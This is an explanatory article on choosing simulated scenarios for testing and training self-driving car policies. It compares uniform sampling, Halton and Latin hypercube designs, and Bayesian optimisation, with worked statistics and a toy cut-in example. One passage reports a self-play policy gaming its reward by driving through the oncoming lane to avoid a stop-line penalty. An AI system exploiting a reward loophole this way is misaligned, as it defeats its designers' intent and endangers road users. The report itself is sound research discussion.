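# Uniform sampling and Bayesian optimisation of rare driving scenarios: effects on testing and training self-driving cars

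## Scenarios, samplers and driving policies

Developers of self-driving cars test their software both on the road and in simulation, and many also train it in simulation. Real driving data take time and money to collect. Fremont, Kim and colleagues pointed out in *Scenic* (2020) that collecting data on the events that matter most, such as crashes, may be dangerous or impossible. A simulator can stage the same near-collision thousands of times without hurting anyone.

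A simulator can only run the situations it is given, and there are too many to run them all, so engineers need a rule for choosing among them. The simplest is uniform sampling, which gives every setting within stated bounds the same chance of being chosen. Other rules are designed to find rare or difficult situations. One of these is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. The choice of rule affects which faults a test uncovers and, where the driving software learns from simulated runs, what it learns.

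The *ego vehicle* is the car whose controller is being tested or trained. Its *driving policy* is the function, usually learned, that turns what the car observes into steering, braking and acceleration. A *scenario* is one traffic situation, written as a list of parameter values that a simulator can run. A *sampler* is the rule for choosing which scenarios to run.

### From a traffic situation to a list of numbers

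"A car from the next lane cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle" is a description that people understand and a simulator cannot execute. Engineers get from one to the other in steps. They call the verbal description a functional scenario. Choosing the quantities that matter and giving each a range turns it into a logical scenario, and picking one value from every range gives a concrete scenario. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) puts the last two steps in set notation. With $\psi_i$ for a parameter and $[a_i, b_i]$ for its range,

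$$LS = \{(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])\}, \qquad CS = \{(\psi_i, x_i) : x_i \in [a_i, b_i]\}.$$

"Scenario" without a qualifier means the concrete kind from here on.

In the *Cut-in* example from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, the ego vehicle drives in the rightmost lane at 100 km/h, with another car 84 m ahead at the same speed. A third car starts 100 m behind in the lane to the left, at 110 km/h, and moves into the rightmost lane once it is 20 m past the ego vehicle. Changing the 20 m to 10 m gives a different scenario. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that continuous parameter ranges give infinitely many scenarios. Even a coarse grid of ten parameters with ten values each has ten billion combinations.

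### One program, many scenarios

Scenic is a programming language for writing such descriptions. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over traffic situations, and each run samples one. The simplified program below describes a cut-in for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

```
param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town04'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

EGO_SPEED = 25                  # metres per second
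GAP = Range(5, 105)             # metres
CLOSING_SPEED = Range(0, 10)    # metres per second

behavior DriveAndBrake():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=EGO_SPEED)
    interrupt when withinDistanceToAnyCars(self, 15):
        take SetBrakeAction(1.0)

behavior CutIn(speed):
    do LaneChangeBehavior(network.laneSectionAt(ego), target_speed=speed)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed)

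ego = new Car with speed EGO_SPEED, with behavior DriveAndBrake()

intruder = new Car offset by (-3.5, GAP + ego.length),
    facing roadDirection,
    with speed EGO_SPEED - CLOSING_SPEED,
    with behavior CutIn(EGO_SPEED - CLOSING_SPEED)

require abs(relative heading of intruder) < 5 deg
```

`Range(5, 105)` draws a number uniformly between 5 and 105. Scenic places the ego vehicle at a random point on the road and the intruder one lane to its left, ahead by the drawn gap. `DriveAndBrake` is a placeholder that a developer would replace with the real driving policy. According to the guide to CARLA's *Scenic* interface, a single command then runs the scenario repeatedly, with new values each time, until the user stops it. One run might have a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 9 m/s, and the next a gap of 80 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s.

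The `require` line rejects draws that place the intruder in an oncoming lane or round a bend. Fremont and colleagues observe that sampling uniformly from all possible arrangements of 12 cars would produce cars facing sideways or backwards, and some that overlap. Uniform sampling therefore always draws from a parameter space that someone has already restricted to sensible scenarios.

The choice of sampler is separate from the description of the traffic, and Scenic's documentation shows how to swap samplers with small edits. If a user writes `VerifaiRange(5, 105)` instead of `Range(5, 105)`, the value is drawn by VerifAI, a companion toolkit. By default VerifAI uses a Halton sequence, which covers the range more evenly than random draws do. Adding one more line selects a cross-entropy sampler, which uses the score from each run to shift later draws towards values that scored badly. VerifAI's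 *Search Techniques* page lists two passive samplers (random and Halton) and three active ones that learn from earlier runs: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation.

### Running and scoring a scenario

The parameter values set how a run begins and what rules the other road users follow. The simulation is a closed loop, in which the ego vehicle's actions affect what it meets next, so the parameter values alone don't determine what happens. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the loop used to test Apollo, an open-source autopilot. At every time step, the simulator sends the state of the world to the Scenic program, the program selects an action for each of the other road users, and the simulator advances by one step. In CARLA, a step lasts a tenth of a second by default. The loop repeats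 until an ending condition is met.

When recorded traffic is played back, the other cars keep to their recorded tracks whatever the ego vehicle does. In a closed loop they can respond to it. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial, for example, has a car that starts to drive only when the ego vehicle comes within 15 m. A cautious policy and a hasty one will meet that car at different times and speeds, even if they start from the same parameter values. The tutorial also shows random behaviours, such as a driver whose braking strength varies from step to step. With these, the same policy can get different results on repeated runs with the same parameter values.

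After the run comes a score, a number that records how well the ego vehicle did, and a threshold below which the run is a failure. (A concrete scenario plus a pass-or-fail criterion makes a test case, in the vocabulary of *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020).) Viswanadha and colleagues checked four things:

- the centre of the ego vehicle stays at least 5 m from the centre of every other vehicle;
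- the projected time until the vehicles come within 5 m of each other never drops below 2 seconds;
- the ego vehicle ends at least 11 m from where it started;
- its average distance from the centre of its lane stays under half a metre.

The 11 m rule catches a car that never moves, which would pass most of the other rules. Apollo sometimes stayed still because its routing request had not been sent. The number of failures a sampler finds depends heavily on the measure. Of 61 runs in which a pedestrian crossed the road, 54 broke the distance rule and 54 the time rule, but only two broke the progress rule and two the lane rule.

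A numerical score is more useful to a search than a pass/fail result. Runs with closest approaches of 6 m and 60 m both pass a 5 m test, but the 6 m run nearly failed, and a sampler that uses the distance can look for worse cases among similar scenarios.

### How policies learn from scenarios

Most learned driving policies are trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, developers record what a competent driver observed and did, then fit the policy to reproduce those actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties for what follows, and shifts towards actions that earned more. Both methods depend on the scenarios supplied. An imitating policy that has never seen an expert respond to a cut-in at 8 m has to extrapolate from gentler ones, and a reinforcement learner that has never met one has received no penalty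 for handling it badly. Some evidence suggests that the mix of scenarios matters. *ChatScene* (2024), a system that uses a language model to generate dangerous scenarios, reports that fine-tuning reinforcement-learned policies on its output cut their collision rates by 9%. Fremont and colleagues found a related effect in a network that detects cars in images. The network did poorly when one car partly hid another, but improved markedly when they raised the share of such images without enlarging the training set, and it did no worse on the original test images. That network only locates cars, and its outputs do not affect its later inputs, so the result applies to driving policies by analogy at best.

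### A cut-in small enough to calculate by hand

Real simulators are too complicated for anyone to know in advance where all the failures are, so it is hard to tell what a sampler has missed. The following invented example avoids this problem. A slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle at a gap $g$ between 5 and 105 m, and the ego vehicle closes on it at a speed $v$ between 0 and 10 m/s. The slower car changes lanes instantly and holds its speed. The ego vehicle reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the two speeds match.

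During the reaction time the gap shrinks by $0.5v$. Removing a speed difference $v$ at 6 m/s² takes another $v^2/(2 \times 6)$ metres. The score is the margin left over:

$$m(g, v) = g - \left(0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12}\right).$$

A score below zero means a collision. At the top closing speed, the ego vehicle crashes if the gap is less than 13.3 m; at the smallest gap, 5 m, it crashes if $v$ exceeds about 5.3 m/s. These *short-gap collisions* fill a wedge in one corner of the rectangle of possible values, about 1.8% of its area.

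The policy also has a fault unrelated to braking distance. We assume that it switches sensors at around 60 m and, when closing fast, stops detecting the other car. Every run with a gap of 60 to 62 m and a closing speed above 8 m/s therefore gets a fixed score of −5. This *60-metre fault* covers 0.4% of the rectangle.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | 105 | pass, best score possible |
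| 63 | 9 | 51.75 | pass |
| 61 | 9 | −5 | 60-metre fault |
| 12 | 9 | 0.75 | narrow pass |
| 8 | 8 | −1.33 | short-gap collision |
| 5 | 10 | −8.33 | short-gap collision, worst score possible |

Scores fall steadily as scenarios approach the short-gap collisions, so scenarios near a bad one score only slightly better. There is no such gradual decline around the 60-metre fault, where a run at 63 m looks entirely safe.

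Regulators use quantities similar to those in this toy example. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long stretches without driver input, and it requires them to avoid any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In the copy held by the legal database Lexploria, the clause on cut-ins makes the duty to avoid a crash depend on the distance between the cars, expressed as a time to collision, and on the other car's sideways movement having been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

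### Rare, hard and extreme

A scenario is *rare* if it has low probability in real traffic, *hard* if the particular policy being tested scores badly on it, and *extreme* if its parameter values lie at the edge of the ranges the tester chose. People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing.

The table shows that the most extreme scenarios are not always the hardest. A gap of 105 m with no closing speed is at a corner of the rectangle, but it is the easiest case in it. At 61 m and 9 m/s, the run fails even though the gap is close to the middle of its range. A tester who tried only the four corners would find the crash at 5 m and 10 m/s but miss the fault near 60 m.

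Hard scenarios need not be rare either. Pedestrians cross roads every day, but Apollo failed most of the runs in which one did, and Viswanadha and colleagues saw it disregard pedestrians that its own display showed. Many rare scenarios are easy, such as one where the ego vehicle drives past a horse and cart on a side road. Hardness also depends on the driving policy. If the ego vehicle in the example reacted in 0.25 s instead of 0.5 s, short-gap collisions would shrink from 1.8% of the rectangle to about 1.0%, with no change in the traffic. Here, an *edge case* must be both rare and hard.

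### Uniform is not natural

Rarity is measured against the *natural distribution*, the frequencies with which scenarios occur on real roads. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes attach probability distributions to a logical scenario's parameter ranges and sample from those. To approximate the natural distribution in the Scenic program above, a developer would replace `Range(5, 105)` with a distribution fitted to recorded gaps. `Range` samples uniformly, so a cut-in at 6 m is as likely as one at 90 m. This helps a tester cover the whole range, but the results would be misleading as a forecast of real traffic.

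Suppose that 1 natural cut-in in 10,000 is a short-gap collision and 1 in 20,000 triggers the 60-metre fault. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented. The *failure rate*, the probability of a failure when scenarios follow the natural distribution, is then 0.015%. Under uniform sampling, about 2.2% of runs fail, nearly 150 times the failure rate. Importance sampling can correct for the difference by reweighting results from one distribution so that they refer to another, but this requires knowing the natural frequencies.

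The 2.2% failure rate also depends on the bounds the tester chose. Increasing the largest gap from 105 m to 205 m halves the rate, even though the policy and the road are unchanged.

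## The case for uniform sampling

To sample uniformly, a tester needs only ranges for the parameters, a random number generator and a way to tell a pass from a failure. The tester can draw 200 cut-ins from the rectangle of gaps and closing speeds without predicting where the ego vehicle will fail. No draw depends on an earlier result, so 200 computers can run them all in the time that one run takes. A sampler that uses earlier scores to choose new scenarios has to wait for some runs to finish.

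Uniform sampling also tests regions where nobody suspects a problem. In the cut-in example, a search that follows falling scores will move towards the short-gap collisions, and the scores around the 60-metre fault would not lead it there. A uniform sampler still puts about 0.4% of its runs in the strip where that fault occurs, however many crashes turn up elsewhere.

The results also support simple statistical claims. Suppose that a share $p$ of the parameter space fails. Each run then counts as 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent runs has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so if $k$ runs fail, the estimate and its standard error (its typical distance from the truth) are

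$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Statisticians call estimation by random draws *Monte Carlo*. With 200 runs and a true share of 2.2%, the standard error is about one percentage point. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so for a given $p$, a scenario with ten parameters needs no more runs than one with two.

Uniform tests are informative even when none of them fail. If a share $p$ of the space fails, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$. After 200 uniform runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that less than 1.5% of the space fails. Hand-picked tests give no such bound. Thaler, Rammerstorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle*, evaluated a learned controller for a mobile robot on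 a single figure-of-eight path, once with obstacles and once without. Two such runs can reveal a fault, but they can't show how much of the remaining space is safe.

### Spreading the runs more evenly

Random draws clump, so some of the 200 cut-ins will nearly repeat each other while parts of the rectangle stay empty. Halton sequences and Latin hypercubes also cover the whole space without favouring any region, but they spread the points more evenly.

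A Halton sequence chooses the parameter values for each run by a fixed rule. For the first parameter, it writes the run number in binary and puts the digits in reverse order after the point, so run 6 (110) becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The values begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and each new one falls in a space left by the earlier ones. The second parameter uses base 3 and begins 1/3, 2/3, 1/9. Further parameters use 5, 7 and the following primes in turn. Scaled to the cut-in example, the first three runs have gaps of 55, 30 and 80 m and closing speeds of 3.3, 6.7 and 1.1 m/s.

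Latin hypercube sampling requires the number of runs to be set in advance. For 200 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 200 equal slices, which are half a metre wide for the gap. It then draws one value from each slice and pairs the gaps with the closing speeds at random.

Neither Latin hypercube sampling nor a Halton sequence helps much in finding a small, isolated fault. A 200-run Latin hypercube always has four runs with gaps between 60 and 62 m, but about 41% of the time all four have closing speeds below 8 m/s and miss the fault. Independent draws miss it 45% of the time. The first 200 points of a standard Halton sequence include three short-gap collisions but no instance of the 60-metre fault. Run 113 comes close, at 60.5 m and 7.94 m/s, but the first hit is run 521. Even spacing helps more when estimating the average of a score that varies smoothly.

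With many parameters, however, the larger prime bases make the early points of a Halton sequence line up in diagonal stripes unless the tester scrambles the digits. The points are also not independent, so the standard error above doesn't strictly apply. To estimate the error, testers commonly repeat the whole design with several random shifts and see how much the answers differ.

### Variety in training

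The counterpart in training is *domain randomisation*, which means changing the simulator's settings at random from one training episode to the next. A policy trained with only one level of tyre grip may come to depend on it. If the grip varies, the policy has to cope with the whole range, which its designers hope includes the real car's grip.

Supporters of uniform sampling argue that, with enough variety and enough driving, difficult situations arise without a deliberate search. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious test so far, in which a group at Apple trained a policy entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow. In *self-play*, a learner trains with or against copies of itself. Here a single neural network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent started at a random place and headed for a goal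 drawn uniformly from the map. The group scripted no scenarios and used no recordings of human driving.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million km, that comes to under $8,000. The roads themselves were few (eight maps with 136 km of lanes, stretched, sheared and flipped into 128 variants), but much else varied:

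| Setting | Variation in training |
|---|---|
| Road users in one simulated world | 1 to 150 |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times normal |
| Weight of the penalty for a collision | 0 to 3, drawn separately for each agent |
| Traffic lights | random timings; all off in 20% of episodes |
| Drivers who at times don't see other vehicles | up to 5% |
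| Drivers who brake sharply without reason | up to 10% |

The random penalty weights produced a mixture of cautious and reckless drivers. An agent could observe its own weights but not those of others, so it had to learn to drive without knowing how cautious or reckless the others were.

The policy then beat specialist systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which builds its tests from recorded city driving, it scored 93.8 out of 100 against a previous best of 92.2. On the test routes of CARLA's public leaderboard, it scored 93, against 90 for the strongest rival the group ran. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions themselves and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

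Their best-known figure, more than 3 million km between incidents, deserves more caution. It comes from a version of Gigaflow that the group tuned for the purpose by removing the noise from the vehicles' dynamics, setting every driver to a safety-first style, restoring regular traffic lights and making each vehicle look 10 cm larger on every side. The result shows that careful copies of one policy rarely hit each other, but it isn't comparable with the crash rate of human drivers in real traffic.

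The study is also only a partial case for undirected sampling. The starting conditions were random, but the group deliberately added the inattentive drivers and the sudden braking, which raised the share of those hazards. The group also filtered the training data. As training went on, ordinary driving made up most of the data, and the policy learned almost nothing from it. The group therefore discarded about 80% of the recorded steps, keeping those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected. In a smaller comparison, the version without this filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks. The study does show that a policy can learn to handle many difficult situations without a search for difficult scenarios.

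It is unclear how much of the success came from scale. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a driving policy with a simple reward, reports a score of 93.1 on the same nuPlan test, using the same learning algorithm and a thousandth of the data. Perhaps the extra experience gives the policy abilities that nuPlan doesn't measure, but the nuPlan score alone can't justify a trillion training steps.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a faster procedural simulator and policies that, again without human demonstrations, transferred to new cities and to driving on the left. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar recipe on a map of Tartu in Estonia and scored only about 30 on the CARLA leaderboard routes where Gigaflow's policy had scored 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size and saw at most 630 years of driving,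 so the gap doesn't refute the argument from scale. They also found strong support for randomisation, since their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until they varied how sharply the car responded to its controls.

Some of the failures in Tartu look harder to fix by adding scenarios. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. Training on more random junctions will not correct this behaviour if the policy is still rewarded for it. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they reviewed to this behaviour, and most of the others to a mismatch between their rule and CARLA's.

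Self-play has its own weakness, because the policy practises with partners who share its habits. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that it often overfits to them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the effect by placing policies among replayed human drivers. A plain self-play policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. The rate fell to 0.7% when they added a training penalty for straying from a model fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty also cut the collision rate from 1.0% to 0.2% when every car ran the same policy, so the gain may not come only from fitting in with people. Cornelisse and colleagues call Gigaflow's combination of reward design and domain randomisation brittle and labour-intensive, but their plain policy used neither, so the comparison doesn't show how well Gigaflow's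 policy would have done.

### What small faults cost

Gigaflow can waste most of its driving because it represents traffic as boxes moving on a map, which takes little computation. A test of complete driving software may also have to simulate cameras and laser scanners, in which case each run takes a lot of computation.

The standard error gives the number of runs. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error $e$, and solving for $n$ gives

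$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}, \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}.$$

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 natural scenarios and a tester wants a relative error of 10%. The formula gives 999,900 runs drawn from the natural distribution, which would produce about a hundred failures. Even then, a 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate. At one minute per run, a single computer would need nearly two years, while a thousand computers would need 17 hours, which is why supporters emphasise parallel running.

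Uniform sampling needs far fewer runs in the cut-in example, because 2.2% of the rectangle fails. Measuring that share to within 10% takes about 4,400 runs. In 200 runs, the tester can expect 3.6 short-gap collisions (the braking failures) and has less than a 3% chance of seeing none. The chance of missing the 60-metre fault in 200 runs is $0.996^{200}$, or 45%, and reducing it to 5% takes 748 runs. Nearly all of those runs pass, many with gaps so long and closing speeds so low that anyone would have expected a pass, but uniform sampling does not use that knowledge.

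Extra parameters make this worse when they lower $p$, even though the number of parameters isn't in the formula. If the 60-metre fault also needs the sun to be within a particular tenth of its possible angles, the failing share drops from 0.4% to 0.04%, and a 95% chance of finding the fault takes about 7,500 runs. A fault that depends on several conditions at once usually has a very small $p$.

### A failure share is not a failure rate

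The statistical claims above hold only for the space that the tester sampled. For the road, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the failure rate as

$$\theta = \int_D I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx,$$

where $D$ is the space of scenarios, $I(x)$ is 1 if scenario $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ is the natural distribution. Uniform sampling estimates the same integral with a constant in place of $Op(x)$.

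No fixed factor converts one result into the other, and the two can even rank policies in opposite orders. Another invented policy has neither of the faults in the example, but loses track of cars that cut in 40 to 41 m ahead at a closing speed of 1 to 2 m/s. This patch is 0.1% of the rectangle, so under uniform sampling the new policy looks 22 times safer than the old one. If 1 in 500 natural cut-ins falls in the patch, the new policy fails in 0.2% of natural cut-ins, 13 times the old policy's 0.015%.

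To study finding and fixing faults, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing in which a policy has one fault, and any test that triggers it leads to a perfect repair. If natural traffic triggers the fault with probability $q$ per run, the expected failure rate in natural traffic after $t$ natural test runs is $q(1-q)^t$. With a test method that triggers it with probability $d$ per run, the expected rate is $q(1-d)^t$, which is lower exactly when $d$ is larger than $q$.

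Uniform sampling passes this test for the 60-metre fault, where $d$ is 0.4% and $q$ is 0.005%. After 200 uniform runs, 45% of the expected risk from the fault remains, compared with 99% after 200 natural ones. For the policy that fails at 40 m, natural runs do better, leaving 67% of the expected risk compared with 82% after uniform runs. A tester who doesn't know where the faults are can't know which case applies. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to how much the risk has fallen. Zhao and colleagues cite an old IBM study in which more than 60% of software faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, so repairing many of them would hardly have changed the failure rate.

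Simulation adds an error that sample size can't remove. In a worked example with made-up figures, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the confidence is only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it to 91%, and the simulator meets the requirement only after its makers improve it. A further 50,000 runs then put the simulated near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Adding the two-point allowance for the simulator's bias gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real road, with 90% confidence. The same kind of calculation on the 500 road scenarios alone gives a narrower range, 2.1% to 4.7%.

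## The case for Bayesian optimisation

Supporters of Bayesian optimisation argue that when each simulation takes a lot of computation, testers should avoid runs whose outcome they could have predicted. Over much of the scenario space, similar scenarios get similar scores, so each result helps predict the scores of nearby scenarios. If a car cuts in 80 m ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s and the ego vehicle has 67 m to spare, a cut-in at 82 m at the same closing speed will almost certainly be safe too. Bayesian optimisation uses such predictions to choose the next run.

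*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the problems that suit the method. Each evaluation takes minutes or hours, so only a few hundred are practical. The score varies continuously with at most about 20 inputs, and no formula or derivatives are available to make the search easier. Testing a driving policy in a detailed simulator often comes close to this description. The idea dates from the 1960s and 1970s, but interest surged after Snoek, Larochelle and Adams used it to tune learning algorithms in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012), where each evaluation means training a whole model.

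### The loop

A Bayesian optimisation of driving scenarios goes through these steps:

1. Run a small initial set of scenarios from across the whole space.
2. Fit a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores. For every scenario that nobody has run, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty.
3. Combine the prediction and the uncertainty into an *acquisition function*, which measures how useful a run would be, and find the scenario where it is best.
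4. Run that scenario in the simulator and record its score.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb of two to five runs per parameter for the initial set. After that, only step 4 uses the simulator. Step 3 may compare thousands of candidate scenarios, but it uses the model, which takes far less computation than the simulator.

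### Predicting the score of an untried scenario

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the scores of any finite set of scenarios as draws from a joint normal distribution, in which similar scenarios have strongly correlated scores. A function called the *kernel* sets the covariance between two scenarios $x$ and $x'$. The squared exponential kernel is a common choice:

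$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma_f$ is how much the score typically varies. Each parameter has a *length scale* $\ell_d$, the distance over which scores stay similar. Two scenarios that differ by one length scale in a single parameter have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three.

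Suppose that $n$ runs have given the scores $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and that $m_0$ is the score the model expects before it has any data. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between the runs, and $k_x$ the list of covariances between an untried scenario $x$ and each run. The model's prediction for $x$ is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m_0 + k_x^\top K^{-1}(s - m_0), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x.$$

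The mean is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between the actual scores and that guess. Nearby runs usually get the largest weights. The variance starts at $\sigma_f^2$ and falls as runs accumulate near $x$. If the simulator has no randomness, it reaches zero at any scenario that has already been run. With fixed kernel settings, the variance depends only on where the runs are, so a surprising score doesn't increase it.

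Testers rarely know the right length scales in advance. A common solution is to choose the settings that make the observed scores most probable. Snoek and colleagues instead averaged over many plausible settings and found the minimum of a standard two-parameter test function in fewer evaluations than with a single best estimate.

### Choosing the next run

A search for failures looks for the lowest score. One simple acquisition rule is the *lower confidence bound*, given in this form in *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025):

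$$\mathrm{LCB}(x) = \mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

The search next runs the scenario for which this number is lowest. With $\kappa = 0$, that is the scenario with the worst predicted score. A larger $\kappa$ favours scenarios with more uncertain predictions, because their true scores might be much worse than predicted.

*Expected improvement* needs no such setting. If $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score so far, a new run improves on it by $s_{\min} - s$ when its score $s$ is lower, and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement under the model's normal distribution is

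$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (s_{\min} - \mu(x))\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{s_{\min} - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. The next run goes where the expected improvement is highest.

### One iteration on the cut-in

Suppose the closing speed in the cut-in example is fixed at 10 m/s, so that only the gap varies. Runs at gaps of 30, 55 and 100 m gave margins of 16.7, 41.7 and 86.7 m. The kernel has a length scale of 25 m and a $\sigma_f$ of 30 m, and $m_0$ is the average of the three margins, 48.3 m. The margins differ from this average by −31.7, −6.7 and +38.3 m.

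For a gap of 5 m, the correlations with the three runs are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.001. Multiplying them by the inverse of the runs' own correlation matrix gives weights of 0.839, −0.386 and 0.060. The prediction and its standard deviation are therefore

$$\mu(5) = 48.3 + 0.839(-31.7) - 0.386(-6.7) + 0.060(38.3) \approx 26.6,$$

$$\sigma(5) = 30\sqrt{1 - 0.457} \approx 22.1.$$

The same calculation at other gaps, with $\kappa = 2$, gives the following values in metres. The last column shows the true margin, which isn't available to the sampler.

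| Gap | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound | Expected improvement | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.6 | 22.1 | −17.6 | 4.7 | −8.3 |
| 7.5 | 24.6 | 20.4 | −16.1 | 4.8 | −5.8 |
| 15 | 19.4 | 14.0 | −8.6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 12.7 |
| 61 | 50.5 | 4.6 | 41.3 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| 78 | 73.5 | 13.5 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 |

The lower confidence bound is lowest at 5 m, so the next run tests that gap and ends in a collision. Expected improvement is highest at about 7.5 m, which would also have caused a collision. Uniform sampling at this closing speed would find a short-gap collision once in 12 runs on average, while the search found one on its fourth run. This comparison slightly overstates the search's advantage, since a tester who started with the smallest gap would have found the collision on the first run.

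The model's prediction for a 5 m gap was wrong by 35 m. The search tried that gap because the prediction was uncertain. With $\kappa = 0$, it would have chosen a gap of about 26 m, where the car passes. The length scale matters just as much. If it were 5 m instead of 25 m, the model would learn almost nothing about gaps between those already tested, and the confidence-bound rule would choose a gap of about 24 or 36 m for the next run, both of which the car passes.

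After the collision at 5 m, the updated model selects about 11 m for the next run, which is another short-gap collision. It gives no priority to 61 m, where the 60-metre fault lies. Because the run at 55 m was safe by a wide margin, the model predicts a margin of about 50 m at 61 m, with a standard deviation of less than 5 m. The true score is 12 standard deviations below that prediction.

### Tests on driving software

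Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to driving in *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization* (2019). They used a Gaussian process to look for parameter values at which a safety measure falls below its threshold. In *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues survey this and similar searches, and observe that most of the scenarios had three inputs or fewer.

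Awasthi and colleagues did not compare the search with random sampling at an equal number of runs, which a study has to do to show that the search is better than chance. They tested a motion planner that uses *model predictive control*, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next stretch of driving. The ego vehicle approached another car on a straight two-lane highway, and they varied both cars' speeds and the initial distance between them. As a baseline, they ran all 1,331 combinations of 11 values for each parameter. The planner left the road in 56 of these runs, and in another 52 its solver could not find a plan from the start.

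They then ran searches with 15 initial runs and a limit of 150, ending each search once it had found both kinds of failure. Some searches used the car's greatest sideways displacement as the score, and others used whether the solver had found a plan. They also compared two acquisition rules. *Thompson sampling* draws one random function from the Gaussian process and runs the scenario that is worst under it, while *probability of improvement* picks the scenario most likely to be worse than any found so far. They ran ten searches for each combination of score and rule, and these typically needed fewer than 100 runs to reach each kind of failure. Five of the ten searches that combined probability of improvement with sideways displacement missed one kind.

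That is far fewer runs than the full grid, but the failures were common enough that random sampling would also find them quickly. Random draws from the same grid would find both kinds of failure after 37 runs on average, and the chance of missing either kind in 150 draws is about 0.4%. A figure of "fewer than 100 runs" therefore shows no advantage over random sampling, and the greedier searches did much worse than random sampling.

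The larger test has the same problem. Awasthi and colleagues added the car's position in its lane, wind and road friction, which brought the grid to 19,800 runs. The planner drove the car off the road in 6,174 of them, and its solver failed at the start in 720. Random draws from this grid would find both kinds of failure after about 28 runs on average, while the searches used 30 initial runs before using the model to choose more. One search needed 472 runs to find a solver failure. Alternating between the two scores made the searches faster and more consistent. This is useful evidence about how to set up a search, but it doesn't settle whether to use one.

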